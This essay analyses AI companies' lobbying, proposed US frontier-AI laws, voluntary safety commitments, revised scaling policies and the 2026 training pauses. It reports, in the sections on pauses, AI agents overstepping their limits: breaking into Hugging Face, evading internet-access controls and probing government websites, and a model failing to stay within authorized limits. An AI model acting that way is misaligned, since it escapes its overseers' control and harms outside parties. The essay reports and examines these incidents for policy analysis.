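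Anthropic's draft took the figures of $1 billion and 50 people from Californian law, where they help to define the risks that a developer must plan for and report. The draft instead used them to limit when the government could intervene, and the word "imminent" limited this further. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents disclosed by leading laboratories had caused harm on that scale. The government might still have persuaded a judge after the Hugging Face break-in, because an incident can reveal a danger much greater than the harm it causes, but doing so quickly would have been difficult.

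Anthropic had a legitimate reason to want a judge involved. Four months earlier, the Commerce Department had forced it to withdraw two models under an export rule of disputed scope, without a published standard or a hearing. A spokesperson defended the draft in The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, saying it gave the government power to block or deter dangerous deployments and required testing, independent evaluation and security. However, court review does not require such a high threshold, since Congress could let an agency act first on a lower threshold and give the company a prompt appeal.

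By 30 November Amodei was again asking for more. He wanted government power to block training as well as releases, and a federal law that would leave states free to go further in most areas. In June, Anthropic had likewise said states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law. Perhaps it considered its October draft strong enough to justify overriding the states.

The Straits Times reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI first called the October draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes his much harsher view of 30 November, that Anthropic's lobbying was consistent with wanting as little democratic oversight as possible on the way to recursive self-improvement. He pointed out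 that the company had supported only one federal bill, which did not contain the measures in Amodei's essay. The criticism is serious, but his claim that all of Anthropic's past lobbying fits this pattern goes too far, because the company backed state transparency laws and opposed the 2025 ban on state regulation.

### Lobbying and election spending

Federal disclosures show that the newer companies quickly increased their lobbying. OpenAI's reported spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta reported spending about $24 million in 2024 on all its lobbying, not just on AI. Wei and colleagues cite the watchdog group Public Citizen, which found that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023 and that industry employed 85% of them. One person Wei and colleagues interviewed said that 77% of senior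 European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI that year were with industry.

Election spending has divided the companies more openly. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. Brockman contributed personally, not on OpenAI's behalf. A super PAC is a political fund that can raise unlimited money but cannot give it directly to candidates. Leading the Future favours a single national framework for AI over a patchwork of state laws. Meta set up its own political funds the same summer to support candidates friendly to AI companies.

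In February 2026, Anthropic announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and opposes preempting state AI laws without strong federal rules. In a race for a New York seat in Congress, Leading the Future campaigned against Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the state assembly, while a fund linked to Public First Action bought advertising to support him.

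These contests show that the AI industry does not have a single position. Anthropic's money has helped politicians who want to regulate Anthropic, which would be surprising if AI companies simply resisted regulation. The spending could still benefit Anthropic commercially if the rules hurt competitors more, or if a reputation for safety attracts customers. Brockman has funded opposition to a politician who wrote one of the few binding state laws, but on 30 November he joined Altman in calling for limits on superintelligence. Someone could consistently want national or international rules and dislike state ones, but there was no national law to replace the state laws his fund opposed.

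### The proposals of 30 November 2026

Amodei wanted any federal law to include five elements. Developers would assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally. Independent testers and auditors would check the models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Companies would have to accept embedded evaluators. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement by delaying the use of each new model to develop the next. The last element, pacing, would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

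OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed the principle that developers should limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, though these limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. A second principle was that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

| | Amodei's proposal | OpenAI's proposal |
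|---|---|---|
| Form | Federal legislation | Shared standards for developers |
| Main restriction | A 60 to 90 day wait before a new model helps build the next; safety thresholds | Limits on AI capability relative to people; safeguards at each threshold |
| First numerical limit | The length of the wait | None |
| Who checks | Outside testers, auditors and embedded evaluators | Not named |
| Who can stop a developer | Government | Not named |

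OpenAI was less specific about enforcement than it had been in 2023, when it wanted an international authority with inspectors. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company did not say where the first limit should be or what would happen to a developer that broke it. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. Agreeing on a principle before designing an institution may be sensible, but a company gives up almost nothing by supporting a limit that has no number or enforcer.

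OpenAI did offer a way to measure progress. It suggested combining other evaluations with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *pᵢ* to each of *N* words that actually come next in a passage, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. If that probability rises to one half, the perplexity falls to 2. Lower scores usually indicate a more capable model, and OpenAI published its scores even though competitors could learn from them.

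Perplexity would have a serious weakness as a legal limit, because developers can improve a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity, for instance by training it to solve problems, giving it tools or letting it work for longer. Two models with the same score could therefore differ greatly in their ability to carry out a cyberattack. OpenAI's other evaluations would have to detect such differences, and somebody other than the developer would need to choose and run them, since a company facing a limit would want its model to seem less capable than it is. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend mainly on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. Monitorability is more closely related to the danger than perplexity is, but it is harder to reduce to one number.

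Amodei's speed limit is easier to enforce but may not slow progress much. Not counting training time, a 60-day wait would allow at most about six generations of models a year in which each helps build the next. A 90-day wait would allow about four, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself would allow 26. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that an agency could extend the legal wait and that Anthropic's own version exempts safety research. The wait limits how often models can improve their successors, but not how large each improvement is. Common Dreams quotes a related objection from Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI, that nothing in the proposal would prevent progress from accelerating dramatically.

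Risk assessments could also become a formality. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic produced a separate compliance framework for California's SB 53 alongside the safety policy it uses in practice. He thinks a company willing to comply only in form could do the same with a required risk report. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, make a more basic argument that nobody can reliably judge how dangerous a future model will be, so government sign-off could give unsafe development a "stamp of approval". If they are right, better auditors would help only a little.

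Others objected to the power the plan would give government. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, complained in Freedom Bunker that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but said nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. His complaint has some merit after the improvised controls of June, and an appeal to a court would partly address it. So Anthropic's October request for judicial review should not count simply as an attempt to weaken the law.

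### Congress in early December

When VandeHei and Allen surveyed the appeals on 2 December, Congress had passed no new AI safety law since Amodei's September essay. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the most detailed of several competing drafts, a 269-page text released in June by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require large frontier developers to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. It would also stop states from regulating AI development for three years, although they could still regulate its use. Unions, consumer groups and a commission of House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times.

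The draft would impose penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, which may be too little to deter the largest companies. Suppose a company could release a model a month early by omitting the required risk disclosures, and the model would bring in $410 million that month. A single continuing violation would cost up to about $30 million, so the company would still have a financial incentive to do this unless it feared lawsuits, lost customers or several penalties at once.

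At the other extreme, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until Congress passed comprehensive regulations. The FRONTIER Act fell between that ban and Anthropic's draft. Amodei's five principles had not yet been turned into a bill. But on exports to China, he named three existing chip bills and wanted them included in the defence bill, according to thezvi.

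The drafts had little time left, because bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and must then be reintroduced. Democrats take control in January, and the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that Anthropic was preparing for this when Amodei published his essay. That may help explain why he asked for more than the October draft contained. A Democratic majority should be more willing to leave state laws in place, but Trump could veto a strict bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

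### Three studies of industry influence

To study the companies' influence more systematically than a list of bills allows, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024. Most were with people at think tanks, universities and advocacy groups, and the interviewees also included a current and a former congressional staffer. The researchers excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They counted a policy as regulatory capture only if its outcome was against the public interest and industry influence had produced that outcome.

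In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence. Agenda-setting includes persuading officials that regulation would help China or that more safety must mean less innovation. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10 and control of information in 9. Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, and attempts to use regulation against competitors came up in only three interviews.

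The study is useful for identifying channels that public records miss, but it shows what experts believed rather than how often influence worked. The researchers found some participants through personal referrals and showed them a list of possible mechanisms, which may have prompted some of the answers. Some of the reasoning is also dated. One expert doubted that developers were trying to block competitors, since the developers had not yet commercialised their products successfully. The leading developers now earn tens of billions of dollars a year, so they have much more to protect.

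Birhane and colleagues developed a list of 27 mechanisms that can enable capture, from lobbying and political donations to exaggerating what AI can do, and looked for them in 100 news articles. They took 25 articles from a collection that experts had assembled on the subject and sampled the other 75 from relevant Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms, with at least one in every article except 11 from Reuters. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of the articles.

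Two people independently labelled the mechanisms in each article. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44 and none of the same ones for 35. They then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels, but the initial disagreement suggests that another team might produce quite different totals. The totals also depended on which articles were chosen, since lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' collection but only 3% of the Reuters sample.

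Not all of the 249 instances are cases of captured regulation, because the list includes breaking existing law and making unsupported claims about a product, either of which can happen without changing any rule. The paper says it does not try to measure the extent of capture, though it goes on to call the problem an emergency. Its classification is useful for deciding what to investigate, but it cannot show how often companies get the policies they want.

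The most recent study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), examines what companies write to regulators. The researchers collected public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Removing duplicates and attachments shorter than two pages left 2,664 comments. They used language models to extract the sources cited and checked samples by hand. Their statistical model accounted for each comment's length, the organisation that wrote it and the proposal it addressed.

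Businesses cited less in their comments than every other type of organisation, whereas one would expect them to cite the most if companies were overwhelming officials with technical evidence. Comments of the same length from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, so companies may leave formal legal argument to them.

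Tran and colleagues also looked for commenters promoting their own work. Thirty-eight commenters, including universities and civil society groups as well as businesses, accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Among businesses, 64% of self-citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38% for universities, but the business figure is based on only 117 citations. Tran and colleagues also claim in their discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often, although their own counts show universities doing so far more.

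A comment with few citations can be as honest and useful as one with many, since a developer may be describing its own systems, about which nobody else has published anything. The study does not examine how commenters used their sources or whether regulators changed a rule in response, and it groups frontier developers with every other kind of business. It is good evidence against the theory that industry dominates these written consultations with better documentation, but it does not cover private meetings, campaign money or draft bills, where a large company may have a much greater advantage.

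### Whether support falls as the cost rises

Companies' positions on bills fit the idea that they support regulation less as it becomes more expensive for them. OpenAI favoured licences for future models but sought lighter duties for current ones. It opposed SB 1047's audits and liability, then expressed support for a softened transparency law in New York. Anthropic was more willing to support disclosure than liability. In its essays it proposed giving government broad power to stop a model, but its draft bill limited that power to extreme cases. Having to stop a model is probably the most expensive of these requirements, since a month's delay could cost a large developer far more than an audit.

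There is some evidence against the idea. Anthropic supported the Illinois audit requirement after backing laws that mainly required disclosure. It also opposed a federal ban that would have saved it the cost of complying with state laws, though that cost was small because it already did most of what they required. In November, Amodei asked for a mandatory wait, which would be expensive for any frontier developer. His support for costly measures has grown over time, as one would expect if he really had become more worried, though it has grown more in essays than in legislation.

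Anthropic's changing position on SB 1047 may be the most informative comparison, because it shows how one company responded to the same bill before and after amendments reduced its duties. Anthropic became more supportive after the amendments, but it had argued that the changes would make the bill better as well as less burdensome. Its increased support therefore doesn't show whether it was motivated by an interest in lower costs or a sincere view about good regulation.

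A company's positions on a handful of bills are weak evidence that cost influences what it supports. Suppose a company takes a position on four bills and supports only the two that would cost it least. If cost had no effect, it would still pick that pair one time in six, because there are six possible pairs. With six bills and support for the cheapest three, the chance falls to one in twenty. The real evidence is weaker than these odds suggest. Companies watch one another and respond to the same political events, so their positions are not independent. Nobody has measured what each bill would cost each company, and an observer who already knows the positions may rank the costs to fit them. Costly bills may also be worse bills, in which case a disinterested expert would oppose them too.

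Bullock has suggested a better test: write the strong federal bill that Amodei's essay describes, then ask whether Anthropic supports it. The test would be more convincing if someone estimated beforehand what the bill would cost each developer, and recorded every amendment the companies requested. OpenAI, Google and Meta should have to answer the same question. If Anthropic kept supporting the bill after legislators had removed any clause that overrode state laws, and spent money to help it pass, Bullock's prediction that the company will oppose strong legislation would be wrong. He has said he would welcome that result.

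## What holds a company to its own promises

Until Congress passes a bill that could put Bullock's test into practice, how companies handle the most dangerous American models depends largely on their own promises. A voluntary commitment is a published promise that no law requires. How much outsiders can learn from it depends on what the company gives up for it and what happens if the company breaks it.

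Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and can ignore it later. Cheap talk can be informative when both sides want the same thing, as when two friends agree by phone where to meet, but it is much less so when the speaker gains from being believed whether or not the statement is true. A costly signal is an action that would not be worth faking. A binding commitment goes further by preventing the company from breaking its promise, or by letting someone else punish it for doing so.

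Suppose pausing a training run costs a company $500 million, and being seen to pause is worth $300 million to it in trust from customers, recruits and officials. A company that doesn't care about safety will carry on, because pausing would lose it $200 million. A company that values the extra safety at $400 million will pause, because it comes out $200 million ahead. Outsiders can therefore tell the two apart. If the pause cost only $200 million, both companies would pause and outsiders couldn't tell them apart. The same is true if outsiders can't check that a pause took place, since either company could claim to have paused without doing so.

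A company that sends an expensive signal of its intentions can still behave differently next year. Existing law makes some promises partly binding. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers may rewrite those frameworks, however, if they publish the changes and give reasons. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. These laws make it risky to lie about a promise, but a company can still change the promise openly.

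### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in 2024. xAI did not sign. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft and reporting what the models could and could not do.

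In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the White House's wording, using evidence each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

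OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. The other ten companies scored lower, with Apple last at 13%. The average across all 16 was about 53%.

All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also advertises the product. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government. The companies scored an average of 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. They averaged 92% on watermarking and similar labels, but companies that made no images or audio got those points automatically. The eight that did make images or audio averaged 84%.

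Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and the individual companies' scores fit the lower figure.

The study measured disclosure, so a company that scored zero on a promise may still have kept it. Apart from public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish what they did, and publishing security details can help thieves. A company that earned a point might have done the same thing without the promise. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for modest steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

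Some of the fault lay with the White House. It asked companies to "advance privacy" without saying what would count, and it asked for protection of model weights from companies that mostly did not train models. The July version of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. Nobody had the job of checking compliance. A company could sign, receive public credit and decide for itself what it had promised. Signing therefore committed a company to little, although the larger developers evidently did more than sign.

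### Promises with an exit

Companies' own safety policies are more detailed than the White House commitments, but they can include exceptions that let companies weaken their safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI added one to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its most dangerous models. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed and conclude that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the reduction and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

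OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met these conditions. The last condition also provides little protection if the rival is very careless. If full protection is 10 and the rival offers 2, OpenAI could satisfy it with 3.

The argument for the exit is that a second dangerous model adds little risk once anyone can use the first. This is reasonable for some kinds of misuse, because a terrorist needs only one model that will help. The argument is weak for loss of control, because every unsafe model is another chance of an accident. If two companies each independently have a 2% chance of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one does is almost 4%. The second company nearly doubles the risk, even though its rival was already taking the same risk.

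Anthropic's original promise was stricter. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic kept that commitment in its 2024 revision and dropped it when it completely rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026.

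The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason is the collective action problem in the two-company game, and it adds that a careful developer who stopped alone would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

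The policy now requires Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls "highly capable" models. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make a strong case that the risk is contained. It must then match or exceed their precautions.

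Neither duty applies if Anthropic cannot tell what its competitors are doing, or if it is in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is probably when a promise to delay would matter most. The old policy required Anthropic to pause unless it changed the rule, while the new one requires it to delay only if it finds good evidence of particular circumstances. Anthropic could have kept the old pledge, at least until the situation it feared arose, by adding an exception for that situation.

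The bar for "highly capable" is also high. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes an outside estimate that comes close to the second test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI. This doesn't establish that Anthropic has met the test, because the policy concerns capabilities in general and compares progress with a different baseline. But Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold, and deciding that it has could oblige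 it to delay.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, defended the new version on the day it appeared. The author pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The author also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, a reader quoted an earlier account of such policies, which said that developers would delay "if needed" to put safeguards in place. The reader thought it would be odd to read into this an unstated exception for cases where no other developer delayed.

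Anthropic's old pledge was never binding, since the company could rewrite it, but people reasonably took it as a statement of what the company would do. A company that expects to abandon a promise under pressure should say so before others rely on it. Anthropic also added some useful duties. It now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, has outside reviewers examine some of these reports, and lets those reviewers publish their disagreements. About once a year, it will hire a third party to check whether it followed its own procedures. These measures make it easier to discover that Anthropic is taking a serious risk, but they don't give any of these outsiders the power to stop it.

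In April, after readers asked for clarification, Anthropic (2026) added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Every company has that freedom, so the addition was not a new commitment. The same web page lists lapses in the policy's first year, all of which Anthropic considered minor. For example, it finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse.

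In May 2025, Anthropic revised a stricter security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, the company applied that standard for the first time, to a new model, Claude Opus 4. It argued that the main danger was many users getting around the safeguards, not a few employees stealing the model. This may well be right, but if an outside regulator had been in charge of the standard, Anthropic would have had to persuade the regulator before the requirement changed.

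### The pauses of 2026

A company can still pause after weakening its promise to do so, and both Anthropic and OpenAI paused in 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic was the second of the leading laboratories to disclose such a pause, after OpenAI. Information about OpenAI's August measures comes from the company's own announcements. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

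| Company and period | What it held back | For how long | What preceded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Some reinforcement learning, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first; the large run until 28 August | Its agents' break-in at Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, summer | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Incidents in which its models took unauthorized actions |
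| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Open-ended when announced | Its agents had evaded restrictions |
| OpenAI, September | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Poor results in internal safety tests |
| Anthropic, November | Initial training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |
| Anthropic, November | Use of new frontier models in research to make later ones more capable | 14 days each | No incident |

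OpenAI probably had little choice about its summer pauses. A company whose agents have just broken into another business faces lawsuits and investigations, and has to find out what went wrong before it risks another break-in. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security. This was expensive, but a company that cared only about money might have done the same. Anthropic's summer pause also followed intrusions by its own models, so it is similarly weak evidence of unusual restraint.

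OpenAI wrote in its 30 November essay that it had paused in September, "at a real competitive cost", to do safety and security work. It did not estimate the cost or say what had led to the pause. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent that had got past controls on its internet access on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI was responding to agents it had failed to contain.

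Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat better evidence. OpenAI gave up the sales it expected from a flagship model. Outsiders could confirm that the model did not appear in October, but not whether it would have been ready by then. Businesses also have good reason to avoid a model that exceeds its instructions, so the lost sales may have been smaller than they appear.

Anthropic's decision to move the start of training from November to January was more voluntary, since Amodei said no incident or credible security concern had prompted it. The company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It has also built restricted computing clusters that make its model weights harder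 to steal.

If the next model would add 10% to revenue at the third quarter's rate, a six-week delay would cost Anthropic about $780 million in sales. The company can still use its computers for other work during the delay, and it may recover some of the lost time. Losing ground to competitors could matter more. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company three months ahead would give up half its lead.

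The rise in Anthropic's share price on the day of the announcement cannot show what investors thought of the delay. ABC News reports that the shares rose 15.9%, which added roughly $190 billion to the company's market value. But *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that a major index was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it.

Tech Trenches mainly objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The best evidence of a delay is Anthropic's share prospectus, where a false statement could have brought lawsuits. According to the post, the company had already told investors there on 26 October that it had put off training a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. This also suggests a commercial motive, because a company would want to protect its most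 valuable asset even if it did not fear a catastrophe.

Anthropic kept releasing products during this period. Tech Trenches lists Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before the share offering. It also reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic held back an earlier Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead. If so, this was a much larger sacrifice than the November delay. It is also hard to measure, because outsiders don't know how soon Anthropic could have safely sold the model or had enough computing power to run it.

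The 14-day wait is less of a burden. If Anthropic finished four frontier models a year, it would be unable to use its newest model in research on more capable ones for 56 days, about 15% of the year, but could keep using the previous model. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. Much of the work that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful, so the boundary between safety research and other research will be hard to police. An embedded evaluator who could see the company's usage records might at least detect an obvious breach.

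Companies were under the most pressure to make the pauses that outsiders could most easily connect to public events. No such event prompted Anthropic's November delay, and almost nobody outside the company could check it. A company could make such delays easier to check by giving its training schedule to an independent auditor in advance and letting the auditor report any change, so that nobody would have to take the company's word for the original date.

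### What the White House Accord binds

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei writes that it also advocates steps similar to Anthropic's earlier promise to admit embedded evaluators. The Accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties, although Trump called it "morally binding". VandeHei and Allen describe it as an agreement to "self-police".

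An outside audit could improve on the 2023 commitments, which provided for no outside check. An auditor can find broken promises that the public would otherwise never hear about. But unless the auditor publishes the findings or reports them to someone with the power to act, the company can ignore a bad audit.

A signatory would also take a political risk by ignoring the Accord. In June the administration had forced Anthropic, without any new law, to withdraw two models, and companies might expect similar treatment if they embarrassed the president. That threat gives the Accord some force, but the president decides when to act on it. He could overlook a serious breach by an ally, or punish a company that had kept all its promises. The Accord therefore gives companies a reason to please the president, which only sometimes requires them to be careful.

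### Boards and trusts

Companies can also try to bind themselves by giving power to people who have less to gain from their profits. OpenAI, for example, began as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board kept control when it created a business to raise money. Most of the directors held no shares. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it.

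More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Employees had been about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion, so many stood to lose a lot of money. Money may not have been their only motive, since the board had explained its decision badly and many employees admired Altman. Still, the directors, who had full legal authority and no shares, could not make their decision last because the company depended on people with a financial interest in it.

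OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business and received about 26% of its shares. Delaware's attorney general obtained a condition that directors must consider only the company's mission when deciding questions of safety and security. This valuable rule stops directors from citing shareholders' profits as a reason to take a risk. But the Foundation now has a large financial interest in the business. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 26% stake would be worth $325 billion, before allowing for any shares issued since. Spending that money on charity would make the interest more admirable but would not remove it. The Foundation and the business also started with largely the same directors.

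Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's business now is. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose. This protects directors who sacrifice profit for safety, but it does much less to make them do so, because only shareholders who own enough stock, and not members of the public whom a model might harm, can sue over how directors strike the balance. A company can also give up the status, as xAI did in 2024.

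Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the directors, comes closer to removing the secondary interest, because its trustees hold no shares. In April 2026 Anthropic gave them power to request an outside review of its risk reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. But the safety policy gives the trustees no veto over changes to it. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The trustees can object to a weaker promise and may later replace directors who voted for it. The founders and employees, who do own shares, can together overrule the Trust.

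### Employees who object

Employees often know about a danger before directors do. VandeHei and Allen relay an Axios report from November that many at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had recently pushed back its release schedule. It is unclear whether the employees' worries caused this, but a company that competes for researchers has good reason to listen to its employees.

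Employees' shares, however, give them a financial reason to oppose a long pause. An Anthropic engineer with 50,000 shares owned about $5.3 million of stock at the closing price on 30 November. If a long pause cut the price by 10%, she would lose more than $500,000. She might support the pause anyway, but she has a conflict of interest much like her employer's. Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their motive for personal gain. But someone who plans to give the money to good causes still has a reason to want more of it, and may feel better about wanting it.

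A company can also use employees' shares to keep them quiet. In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. Anthropic's current policy rules out agreements that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company commits to protecting them from retaliation and sending the board a summary every quarter. If Anthropic confirms a breach that creates a serious safety risk, it must tell the board, and it "may" tell the public but does not have to.

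SB 53 legally protects employees who work on the most serious risks and report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. This protection is more reliable than a company's promise because the company cannot withdraw it when a complaint becomes inconvenient. But employees can report only what they know. In July Anthropic stopped sharing its complete risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance, citing the sensitivity of some of the information and the company's growth. It promised to share the complete reports with at least 200 people, and other cleared staff get a version with minimal cuts. The restriction may prevent leaks of dangerous details, but it also reduces the number of people who could notice that a report is wrong.

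Whistleblowers and worried researchers can oppose the secondary interest, but they don't remove it. They can be effective, as in 2023, when OpenAI's employees brought back a chief executive by threatening to leave. The same threat could presumably stop a dangerous training run, but only if a large number of people agreed that the run was dangerous and were willing to risk their own money.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

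A company that cannot remove its conflict of interest can at least admit it. Anthropic discusses the tension between safety and revenue in its prospectus, and Amodei wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Mowshowitz quotes this line on thezvi. Being open about the conflict seems bound to help, because listeners can take the speaker's interest into account.

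Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in "The Dirt on Coming Clean" (2005). Some participants estimated the value of a jar of coins they saw only briefly and from a distance. They were advised by other participants, who could study the jar closely. The researchers paid some advisers more when the estimates were accurate and others more when they were high. Some of the advisers with an incentive to push estimates up advised people who knew about the incentive, and the others advised people who did not.

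Advisers who earned more from accurate estimates suggested about $16 on average. Those with a hidden incentive to exaggerate suggested about $20, and those whose incentive was disclosed suggested about $24. The estimators discounted the advice more when they knew about the conflict, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Disclosure left the estimators with less money and their advisers with more. Cain and his colleagues thought advisers may have exaggerated to counter the expected discount, and may also have felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

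The coin game differs from a Senate hearing in at least two ways. The advisers in the game were strangers with no reputation to protect, whereas Amodei and Altman will have to deal with the same legislators again. Legislators can also consult other experts, which the estimators could not do. But like the estimators, a senator who learns that Anthropic would profit from a rule still has to guess how much to discount its advice.

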